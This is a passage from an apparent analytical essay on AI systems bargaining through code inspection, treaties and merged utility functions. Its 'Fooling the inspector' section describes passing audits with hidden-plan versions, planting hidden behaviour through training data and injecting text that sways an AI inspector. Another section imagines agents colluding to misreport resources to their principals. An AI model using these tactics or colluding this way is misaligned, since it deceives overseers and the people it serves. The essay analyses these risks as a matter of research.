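4. The old systems shut down, or keep only what the bargain allows them.

Wei Dai's proposal that two systems could merge their goals needs something like this so that neither has to take the other's word for what the merged system is.

The third step looks like another Prisoner's Dilemma, because A might keep its own resources after B transfers its share. The builders can remove that temptation by designing the new system to return B's resources, or use them only for B, unless A's arrive too.

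Joint construction would address the true-copy objection. A would not need a genuine copy of B's old system, and how that system would have behaved would no longer matter much. Neither side would have to open its own machines to the other, and both would be equally able to observe the building site and interfere with it.

But somebody has to supply the new system's chips, compilers and measuring instruments. If B's factories made the chips, A faces the problem of altered circuits again. Wheeler's method could help with the compilers, and each side could choose parts at random from the other's stock.

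The parties could also run the new system on two sets of machines, one supplied by each side, and allow an action only when both give the same answer. A rigged set could then block an action but could not cause one alone. The calculations would have to come out exactly the same on both sets, which is difficult to arrange for neural networks. Blocking actions can also be useful to a cheat. The emperor, for example, stopped the appeals commission of the Empire's Chamber Court from working by suspending it, without needing to control its judgments.

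If the new system is a trained neural network, neither side could learn what it will do by watching it being built, and either side might secretly add training examples designed to plant a hidden behaviour. A simpler program would avoid these problems, but it would cover only the situations its designers had foreseen.

Joint construction also would not show what each party had kept back. If A secretly kept some of its chips, the new system would have a hidden rival from its first day.

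Still, the parties would not need a perfect count. Suppose each has 100 units of computing and A hides 20. The new system would start with 180, nine times as much as A kept, and might be strong enough to enforce the bargain anyway. This works only if strength depends mostly on quantity. A nine-to-one advantage in computing might not protect B if A had kept back a vial of smallpox.

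## How can inspection be used to manipulate?

Suppose each community in the valley has a true copy of the other's system and can tell what that system will do. B can then check whether A will keep a bargain. But A can also study B's system to learn how little B will accept, and can show B threats that B would rather not have seen. Most of these dangers are familiar from human diplomacy, but some depend on things only programs can do.

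### When the other side can see your limit

Suppose A and B are splitting $100, and B's program accepts any offer above $10. If A can't read the program and thinks B's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $10 to $60, A's best offer is $55. If A can read the program, it offers $11 and keeps $89. Inspection has cost B $44, and A hasn't broken any promise.

Diplomats have long tried to learn each other's limits. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, Japan wanted 70% as much battleship tonnage as the United States. American codebreakers read a telegram authorizing Japan's delegates to settle for 60%, so the American negotiators held out for that figure and got it.

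Something similar happens on blockchains, public records that many computers maintain together. People use them to run programs that carry out trades automatically. Orders are often visible before they take effect, and the intermediary who assembles the next batch can simulate what each order will do. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes how these intermediaries place their own orders just before or after other people's. If a buyer's order allows a price of up to $105 for something that costs $100, an intermediary can buy the item first and resell it to the buyer for $105.

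Sun and colleagues also describe auctioneers who add fake bids. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. With bids of $90 and $50, the winner should pay $50, but an auctioneer who has seen both can invent a bid of $89 and make the winner pay that instead. Sun and colleagues say that millions to billions of dollars are at stake in such systems, and mention a loss of $20 million from one kind of exploit. Several of them work for blockchain organisations and want more research on the technology, though the losses they report reflect badly on it.

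B's best reply is a firmer program. If A can see that B refuses anything below $50, A will offer $50. B could also refuse low offers only some of the time, which does less damage if the two sides have slightly different ideas of fairness. If B accepts an $11 offer 55% of the time, A averages 0.55 × $89, or about $49, which is less than the $50 A would keep by offering half.

Critch and colleagues proved that nobody can cheat DUPOC, but B can still get a bad price, because A can provably keep a bargain that gives B only $11.

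### Threats that B can believe

Inspection can also make a threat credible. Suppose A threatens to burn B's granaries unless B hands over three harvests' worth of grain. If A attacked, B would lose five harvests and A would lose one. Once B has refused, A would only lose by attacking, so B can reasonably ignore the threat. But if A shows B a program that will attack whenever B refuses, B does better to hand over the grain.

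The ability to make believable promises therefore makes threats believable too. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* warns that transparency could make aggressive commitments more attractive for this reason. Leskelä mentions a Cold War example, a Soviet system that could presumably order nuclear retaliation based on sensor readings with very little human involvement. The Soviets told outsiders little about it, which limited its value as a threat.

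Leskelä thinks AI systems will find it easier to commit to cooperation than to extortion, because the victim of a threat can decline to inspect it. A kidnapper, for example, could hardly get a lawyer to write an enforceable contract that made him kill his hostages. Suppose A must bind itself before it knows whether B will look, and B pays only if it looks. If r is the chance that B looks, the threat is worth

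3r − (1 − r) = 4r − 1

harvests to A. It pays only if r is above 1/4, so B is safe from a calculating rival that expects it to look less often than that.

This defence is harder to use when B has to read A's program to check that A will keep the bargain. A sealed box that reported only whether there was a deal might help. Leskelä also makes an exception for simple automatic devices, which a victim may understand at a glance. Her argument is a conjecture that nobody seems to have tested on AI systems.

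B could instead try to change what A threatens. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a local market. Bob has told his AI agent to care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 as about stopping the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is just as likely to make the agent give in. If the agent refuses and she carries out this threat, Bob loses nothing.

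Researchers call the goal Bob has given his agent a surrogate goal. To test whether language models could adopt one, Oesterheld and colleagues built 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. They wanted the models to give in to both equally often. Explaining the goal in a prompt worked poorly, while extra training and a procedure with three separate prompts both worked much better. In the first prompt, the model detected a threat to burn money. In the second, it translated that threat into an ordinary one, and in the third, it responded to the translation without seeing the original.

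The researchers also tested 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for other reasons, because an agent that always tried to save banknotes from fire would cause problems. The three-prompt procedure changed the models' choices in these scenarios by about 1–5%, while extra training changed them by about 9%.

These results show that the method is feasible, but the models were old by 2026 and could only give in or refuse. The experiment also tested only the target of the threat. For the method to work, Alice would have to believe that Bob's agent cared about burned money. She would also need a reason to switch threats, which Bob could give her by making his agent slightly less likely to give in to ordinary ones. If she switched, she could still extort things from him, but her failed threats would no longer hurt him.

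### The race to commit first

If a program gets a better deal by visibly committing to a firm position, each side wants to commit first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that this could push AI systems to commit too early. He compares it to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do it, they crash.

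Kokotajlo's argument is about agents that judge every choice purely by its expected consequences. If such an agent learns that a rival has already made a binding demand, it will give in when fighting would be worse. An agent that keeps thinking about its rivals may therefore discover that it has to yield. It can make them yield instead by committing early, but it may do so before it understands the commitment.

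Committing quickly can then leave both sides with nothing. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either has verified what the other has done. Suppose the resource is worth $100 and A could get $50 by waiting. If A thinks there is a 90% chance that B will see its demand in time and accept $40, committing is worth an average of $54 to A (90% of $60). B may reason the same way, in which case both demand $60 and get nothing.

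Even a sincere wish for fairness may not prevent this. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that commit to punishing bullies but judge bullying by different rules. Suppose A and B are splitting $100, and A has no use for more than $50. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of the two gains, so each gets $50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for, which is $50 for A and $100 for B, so A gets about $33 and B about $67. If A insists on the first solution and B on the second, their demands add up to about $117.

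Reading each other's code doesn't necessarily help. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) describe two AI assistants arranging a meeting for their principals. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, the reverse is true of slot 2, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0.

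Suppose the first principal expects the second to submit a flexible program, which chooses slot 2 unless the other program is "always slot 1", in which case it chooses slot 1. The first principal's best choice is then "always slot 1". But the second may reason the same way and submit "always slot 2". They then never meet, because each tried to exploit a flexible program that the other didn't submit.

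The examples show that such collisions are possible, but any estimate of how often AI systems would race to commit is conjecture. Kokotajlo calls his claims "weakly held" and says he isn't certain that the problem is big, though he later added that it was among the most important things to think about. Human threats and fights are fairly rare, but he doubts this is reassuring about AI systems, which could make drastic commitments by changing their code and might care less about their reputations. Sun and colleagues cite experiments in which an AI agent learned to propose contracts that gave it nearly all the gains from cooperation. Moving first benefited the agent but didn't cause a collision.

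A 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argued that superintelligent systems could avoid commitment races. Within days, its author found a possibly fatal flaw, and now hopes only that the proposed solution would stop a small overlap between demands from turning into a disaster.

The basic danger predates AI. Leskelä notes that armies have committed themselves by mobilising troops who would be too hard to recall. One proposed remedy is a waiting period, in which each side can see the other's commitment and withdraw its own before either becomes final. But the sides could then race to announce what they will do when the period ends.

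### Softening the fight

Conditional commitments cannot prevent a collision if their terms conflict. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for agreements that help even when the parties cannot settle who would have won. A safe Pareto improvement changes how the parties handle a dispute so that, whatever they would otherwise have done, none of them is worse off and at least one is better off.

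In an example from DiGiovanni and colleagues, two parties that would otherwise fight over territory tell their agents to hold a lottery instead. Each party has the same chance of winning the lottery as it would have had of winning the war. In Fearon's $100 example, each side could then expect $50 instead of $30.

The same can be done when the parties might bluff or back down. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) has an example that fits a field claimed by both communities in the valley. Each can send soldiers or hold back. B could also abandon its claim, which would be worth 8 to A and 0 to B, but B would never choose this because holding back is always better for it.

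The communities agree to settle the matter by each secretly writing "send" or "hold back" and then revealing their answers together. The table lists A's payoff first.

| What they choose | Real dispute | On paper |
|---|---|---|
| **Both hold back** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| **Only A sends soldiers** | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| **Only B sends soldiers** | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| **Both send soldiers** | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |

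Unless both write "send", B abandons its claim and A pays B the amount needed to reach the payoffs in the last column. For example, A pays 4 if both write "hold back". If both write "send", they draw lots to decide whether they really fight (a 5 in 12 chance) or both hold back.

Every payoff v in the real dispute becomes 0.5v + 2.5 on paper. This does not change which choice is better for either side, so each has the same reasons to write "send" as it had to send soldiers. If both sides behave the same way in the two versions, neither does worse and at least one does better. Neither has to admit in advance that it would have backed down.

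The proof assumes that they behave the same way. Both must also carry out the result, including a real fight if the lots require it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) argue in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* that outsiders can check whether parties obeyed an agreement like this if the lots are drawn publicly. Oesterheld and Conitzer's original scheme is harder to check because the principals give their agents goals that differ from the principals' own, so a rival needs to see how the agents make decisions.

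This method cannot improve some disputes. If B could not abandon its claim, the payoffs would already add up to 6 whenever at least one side held back, and payments between the two could not help. For such cases, Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest selling a bet to an outsider. The communities would never fight, but if both wrote "send" they would pay the outsider 24 and each end up with −9 as before. An outsider who expected each to write "send" one time in six would value the bet at 24/36, or about 0.67, and the communities could split what the outsider paid for it. But the outsider would profit if both wrote "send", so the scheme works only if the outsider cannot influence what they write.

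The parties may also disagree about which improvement to choose. DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution, in which programs that are about to make conflicting choices look for an outcome both would accept. They prove that, under certain beliefs, each side does at least as well if it is willing to accept the least it could get in any efficient outcome. In the meeting example, that minimum is 1 for each side, so they would meet in slot 3 instead of missing each other.

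This guarantee offers less protection in other disputes. When A and B are splitting $100, giving everything to B is efficient, so A could still get $0. The proof also requires each side to be sure that the other will not punish it for being willing to renegotiate. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes plans to test whether AI models behave or reason in ways that would block safe Pareto improvements.

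### Fooling the inspector

A party can prepare its system for the inspection, even without planning any particular lie, by making many versions and submitting one that passes. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, the best audit found hidden behaviour 58% of the time. If A has five versions with a hidden plan, and each independently has a 42% chance of passing such an audit, there is about a 93% chance that at least one will pass.

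B can make this harder by keeping its tests secret until A has submitted a single version. A could record a hash of its system before the tests begin, so that B would notice if A later swapped in a different one. But A can still build its own version of B's tests and practise on that. Governments prepared in much the same way when they cleaned up laboratories before visits, so only the speed and number of rehearsals would be new.

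A less familiar danger is that the material an AI inspector reads may influence it. A language model receives both its instructions and its evidence as text, and doesn't always distinguish between them. Text in A's files might therefore lead B's inspector to overlook a problem or change its standard of proof. People flatter and bribe human inspectors too, but with an AI inspector, A could practise on thousands of copies first.

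Oesterheld and colleagues had a related worry that the wording of a threat might affect the decision, so their three-prompt procedure kept the original threat out of the final prompt. B could similarly have one copy of its inspector read A's files and fill in a short form, and another copy decide from the form alone. The first copy could still fill in the form wrongly. A simple proof checker would be safer because it only follows fixed rules, but it needs a proof about A's system, and nobody knows how to write one for most of what a large neural network does.

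### When one side reads better

Both sides may have full access and still learn very different amounts. Leskelä expects AI systems to have different abilities and blind spots, which could make it worthwhile for some of them to hide their intentions.

Suppose B thinks there is a 30% chance that A's system has a hidden plan to break the bargain. B believes its inspection would find such a plan 90% of the time, but the real figure is 20% because A's system is much more sophisticated. The inspection finds nothing, and B concludes that the risk has fallen to about 4%, when it is actually about 26%.

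B is now 96% confident that A will keep its promise, although only 74% confidence is justified. Because 96% is above the 83% threshold in the stag hunt, B keeps its own promise. Without an inspection, B would have stayed at 70% and protected itself. Meanwhile, A has read B's program correctly and knows the lowest offer B will accept.

The calculation shows how false confidence could do harm, but not how often it would. There are precedents for such harm, though. British and French officials had similar false confidence in their inspections of Germany in the 1920s. On blockchains, intermediaries can simulate everyone's orders before choosing their own, but ordinary traders cannot simulate the intermediaries' orders.

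B could hide harmful behaviour in some of its own systems and count how many its inspectors find. This would correct a badly mistaken estimate of the inspectors' ability, unless A can hide things in ways B has never thought of. It would be better for A to supply evidence that B can check without being as clever as A. For example, checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. Sun and colleagues reported in 2023 that cryptographic tools could prove what small neural networks had computed, and that this took 10 to 20 times as long as running the networks normally. But each proof covers only one answer from a network, so B would still have to know which cases to ask about.

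### Agents that side with each other

Agents that can trust each other might also cooperate against the people they work for. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* uses the term "delegation games" for situations in which several principals each leave decisions to an AI agent. Suppose A's and B's agents are dividing $100, and both agents would like more computing power for themselves. They could report that only $80 was available, give each principal $40 and spend the remaining $20 on computers.

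Corrupt human agents have trouble making such deals because they can't easily trust each other. In 1475 Louis XI of France granted pensions to several of the English king's councillors. Lord Hastings took the money but refused to sign a receipt, since it would have been evidence against him.

Principals could use this distrust by offering a reward to whichever agent exposes the other, which would put the agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma. But if the agents can read each other's code, each can commit to staying silent as long as the other does. The folk theorem for conditional commitments applies to this secret bargain as well as to the one the principals wanted.

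The theorem shows only that such a bargain could be stable. We can only conjecture whether AI agents would want one, which depends on whether their goals differ from their principals'. Pricing programs have allegedly colluded to keep prices high, but this can benefit the companies that use them.

Principals could stop their agents from reading each other directly and have a separate mediator check both. Sun and colleagues warn that a mediator could take bribes to misreport what an agent is running, with little risk if no single agent can prove the mediator cheated. The principals could each appoint a mediator and compare the two reports. But if the mediators are AI systems that can read each other, they could use that access to agree on a false report.

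## What can inspection not settle?

Suppose none of these tricks works, and each community in the valley has a true copy of the other's system, reads it correctly and learns nothing it could use for extortion. B can then be sure that A's system will keep its promise as that system interprets it. But B may interpret the promise differently, A's leaders may switch the system off, and a later version may interpret the same words in a new way.

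### Binding an agent to a text

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article on international law, proposes a way to tie AI agents to a written agreement. States would negotiate a treaty and build their agents to follow instructions except where that would break it. In one version, an agent would reason as follows before accepting a goal or taking a step:

1. It looks for ways in which the goal or step might break the treaty.
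2. It finds the relevant clause and works out what the clause could plausibly mean.
3. If the text is unclear, it consults other international law or the rulings of a tribunal set up under the treaty.
4. It estimates how likely the step is to be a breach.
5. If the risk is higher than the treaty allows, it refuses. Otherwise it carries on.

AI systems can already do some of this. In 2025 somebody anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the Jessup competition, a mock trial in international law. The arguments received average to superior scores, although the judges found their legal analysis weak. According to the article, today's agents are too unreliable for the scheme, but better ones should arrive fairly soon.

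The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the usual rules for reading a treaty. An interpreter gives the words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and considers how the parties have applied it since. These rules often leave more than one defensible reading.

Suppose the valley's stream supplies 100 barrels of water a day, and the treaty gives each community "enough water for its fields". A has cleared new fields since signing. A's agent counts the new fields and claims 70 barrels. B's agent counts only the fields that existed at signing and claims 50. The claims add up to 120 barrels, yet each side can inspect the other's agent and find that it intends to obey the treaty.

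A neutral judge would look for the best reading of a treaty, while a government's own lawyer looks for a defensible reading that suits the government. According to the article, states would be unlikely to use agents that ignored their interests when several readings were defensible, but they might accept small differences between their agents in order to have a treaty.

Inspection could let the communities put thousands of imaginary cases to both agents before signing and see where the answers differ, which earlier negotiators could not do. The cases would probably include new fields. But finding a disagreement early can also prevent a treaty, as it might have at Augsburg, where each side signed partly because it expected its own reading to win.

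No treaty can cover every case, so the article considers a tribunal of human judges whose rulings the agents would follow. Inspecting an agent would then show B only that the agent will obey the judges. Future judges might drift from what the communities wanted, and a community that disliked their rulings might leave the treaty.

An agent loyal to its state also has a reason to look for loopholes. It might conclude that the treaty doesn't apply to it because it never signed the treaty and is not legally an official of a state that did. The parties could close this loophole by naming the agents in the treaty. It is harder to stop a state from dividing a forbidden operation among many agents, each acting lawfully on its own. An accurate inspection might reveal that an agent is willing to use such loopholes, but the parties would still have to rewrite the treaty to close them.

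A state could even fabricate evidence about what the treaty means. Agents would consider how the parties had applied the treaty, so many false reports could change their interpretation. The article cites 2025 studies of a pro-Russian network that published up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence language models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false claims at least 33% of the time. Agents that accepted only authenticated records would be harder to mislead.

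### The people behind the agent

A treaty-following agent refuses orders to break the treaty, but its principal doesn't have to keep using it. A's leaders could switch it off and give the job to soldiers, another ministry's agents or a private company. B would not learn any of this from inspecting the agent.

The article argues that a state is legally responsible for its agents because it can switch them off at any moment. This gives the state "effective control" over the agents, so their actions count as its own. But A's leaders can also use the off switch to escape the promise that B inspected. The agent cannot bind them, just as Sigismund's safe-conduct could not bind the council that tried Hus.

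The agent's refusal would still help somewhat. An agent without such limits is a more convenient accomplice than a human official, because it is less likely to object on moral grounds or talk to a newspaper, and it can't be imprisoned. The article cites experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did. If A relied on treaty-following agents for most of its work, its leaders would also have to replace many of them before breaking the treaty, and B might notice the preparations.

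B could ask A's leaders to give up the off switch, but they would have good reason to refuse, because they might need it if their own system malfunctioned.

### When "person" changes its meaning

Suppose the communities agree to divide every harvest equally among the people in the valley. A has 600 people and B has 400, so A gets 60% and B gets 40%. Each community has inspected the other's system, and both systems keep the agreement for thirty years.

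A then replaces its system with a more capable one. By this time A also runs 1,000 computer programs that remember, make plans and ask people not to switch them off. After careful consideration, the new system concludes that these programs are persons. A now has 1,600 of the valley's 2,000 persons, so the system claims 80% of the harvest, leaving B with 20%, and plans to sell the extra grain to pay for the programs' electricity.

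Nobody has lied. A's new system believes it is keeping the old promise, and even a perfect inspection of the old system would not have revealed this claim, because the old system had never considered whether the programs are persons. B thinks they are not and regards the claim as theft. The communities disagree about what a person is, and B can't settle that by reading A's code more closely.

The communities could try to prevent this by freezing their systems, or at least the definition of a person, on the day they sign. *Treaty-Following AI* mentions locking approved models against changes. B would keep its 40%, but a system that cannot learn would fall behind its competitors. It is also hard to let a system learn facts while keeping its values fixed, since learning what a program can feel may change whether it seems to be a person. If the programs are persons, the communities would have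 committed to denying 1,000 of them a share indefinitely.

B could instead inspect each new system before A starts using it, and so learn about the new definition in time to object. This gives B only a warning unless it can also block the system, in which case it can demand concessions for every improvement A wants to make. The article also asks whether agents that help to develop AI could ensure that their successors follow the same treaty. These agents might need so much access and authority that states would refuse to grant it, and agents with unintended goals could misuse it.

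A third remedy is to reopen the terms periodically, perhaps every ten years, so that both communities can act on what they have learned. But each review is a new bargain, and a community that has grown stronger can demand more. Inspection doesn't change the balance of power or provide an enforcer for the old terms. In Fearon's example of preventive war, B attacked because it expected this kind of renegotiation.

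I would write down each community's percentage of the harvest and avoid the word "person", much as the negotiators at Westphalia replaced disputed meanings with a date. The communities would have to accept that their shares no longer changed with births and deaths. This doesn't work for promises that can't be restated as percentages, such as a promise not to kill any person.

### Merging into one system

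Rivals could also merge into a single party instead of relying on promises to each other. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares AI systems with companies, which can cooperate by trading or by merging. Companies that merge save the cost of negotiating and enforcing contracts, but they still have to supervise managers who have interests of their own. Dai argues that AI systems that merged by jointly building a new system could avoid this supervision, because they would have to check the new system's goals only once, while building it.

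The agreement would take the form of a utility function, which gives every outcome a number according to how much a party values it. If U_A and U_B are the two parties' functions, the merged system would maximise the expected value of

w_A U_A + w_B U_B

where the weights w_A and w_B add up to 1. (They have nothing to do with the weights of a neural network.) A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports this formula. Suppose both parties and the merged system follow standard decision theory and agree on how likely everything is. If the merged system is indifferent between two options whenever both parties are, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs, plus a constant.

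The theorem leaves open how to choose the weights, as *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) points out. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) suggests that the parties could bargain over them. Suppose each community's utility is the square root of its share of the valley, so that its first fields matter most. If A's share is x, the merged system will choose the x for which

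x/(1 − x) = (w_A/w_B)²

Equal weights give each community half the valley. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give A about 69%, and a 60:40 split requires weights of about 0.55 and 0.45. The communities therefore still have to settle the same question, but they argue about weights instead of land.

Inspection cannot settle that argument, because a utility function has no natural unit. If A doubles every number in its function, the function still ranks all options and gambles in the same order, so it describes A's values just as accurately. But with equal weights, A would now get 80% of the valley, and B could not accuse A of lying.

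The parties could agree on a common scale, for example by giving each side's worst outcome a 0 and its best a 1, but different scales lead to different divisions. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* argues for choosing the division directly with a bargaining solution rather than starting with a common scale. The parties would then have to agree on which solution to use.

Less than two months after proposing mergers, Dai found cases in which the formula fails. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) imagines one AI system that wants at least 60% of the universe turned into paperclips and another that wants at least 60% turned into staples. Each system's utility is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If a merged system weighted the two goals equally, it would pursue whichever had the better chance of success, even if the chances were 51% and 49%. The system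 with the worse chance would foresee this and refuse to merge.

Both rivals might accept a coin toss between two outcomes, but under standard decision theory, a system never values the toss more than the better outcome. The rivals would have to toss the coin before building the system, or build one that is irrational by the theory's standards. Religious rivals could face the same problem if each thought half a shrine was worth nothing.

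Rivals who disagree about facts face another difficulty. In Dai's second example, two systems find a locked safe. Its contents are worth 3 to each of them, and trying a combination costs a dollar that each could otherwise use to gain 2. Each is 90% sure of a different combination, so each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from trying its own. A merged system that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance and expect only 1.35 from trying it. Because that is less than 2, the merged system would leave the safe alone, so both systems would reject the merger.

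*Servant of Many Masters* (2017) proposes that the merged system give more weight over time to the party whose beliefs predict events better. Suppose A is 80% sure that next summer will be dry and B is 80% sure that it will be wet. They start with equal weights. If the summer is dry, A's weight rises to 0.8 and B's falls to 0.2, and if it is wet, the reverse happens. Each expects its own weight to average 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so both prefer this to a fixed weight of 0.5. But one party will end up with only 0.2, and the people of that community may want their old system back.

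Differences in patience matter too. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) deals with parties that discount the future at different rates. Suppose A values each year's harvest at 80% of the previous year's and B at 95%. If they start with equal weights, B's wishes will count for about 97% of the total by the twentieth year. A can accept this at the start because it cares little about harvests so far away. To keep to this plan, a merged system has to take account of how long ago the parties merged. If it recalculated every year as if it had just begun, it would return to equal weights.

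All of this requires utility functions that somebody can write down. A trained system's values may be spread throughout its neural network, and a community's values may be even harder to write down. The parties could train a new network on compromises they had both approved, but that network would be as hard to predict as any other trained system. They could instead keep both old networks and let each score every option, but each would have a reason to exaggerate its scores.

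If merging brings large advantages, systems with simple goals might benefit most, because they could specify their goals exactly. This would be harder for a system that represented everything a community cared about. This is speculation, but it should worry people who expect mergers to protect human values.

Leaders' ability to shut down their AI systems is also an obstacle to merging them. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* observes that a system that lets people shut it down or change it apparently could not merge with one that doesn't, or with one that allows this in a different way. The communities behind the two systems would have to share control of the merged system or both give it up.

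### Promises that later bargains dilute

Other parties may arrive after the merger. Suppose A and B have merged with equal weights when a third community, C, arrives with as much land as each of them had. The merged system offers C a weight of one third, so B's weight falls from a half to a third. The total land has grown by half, so B's share still equals its original land. But if B's share is used to build shrines and C's is used to tear them down, B will end up with very few shrines even though it has the resources it was promised.

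The merged system might accept such a deal even though it gives weight to B's wishes. If admitting C benefits A by 3 and harms B by 2, the weighted total rises by 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5. B could have learned from the formula that the system would make such trades, but not who would propose one.

B could allow for the risk when it first negotiates. If there is a 30% chance that later bargains will halve the value of a promise, the promise is worth 85% of its apparent value, and B can ask for more in return. B needs only a reasonable estimate of how many bargains will follow and with whom.

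The parties could also write the dilution into the promise. Suppose the merged system expects to make bargains with five partners and wants to give each an amount X. It could promise each 5X/N, where N is the number of partners it ends up with. If there are ten, each gets half of X. But a partner could split itself into several and collect several shares, and the merged system could invent partners to reduce what it owed the real ones. Paying partners according to what they contribute would make both tricks less profitable.

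B might prefer a veto over later bargains, or a guarantee that none of them will leave it worse off. Either would protect its shrines, but B could then block an agreement with C that would prevent a war. C would probably demand the same protection before joining, and each new veto would make it harder to reach an agreement with the next community.
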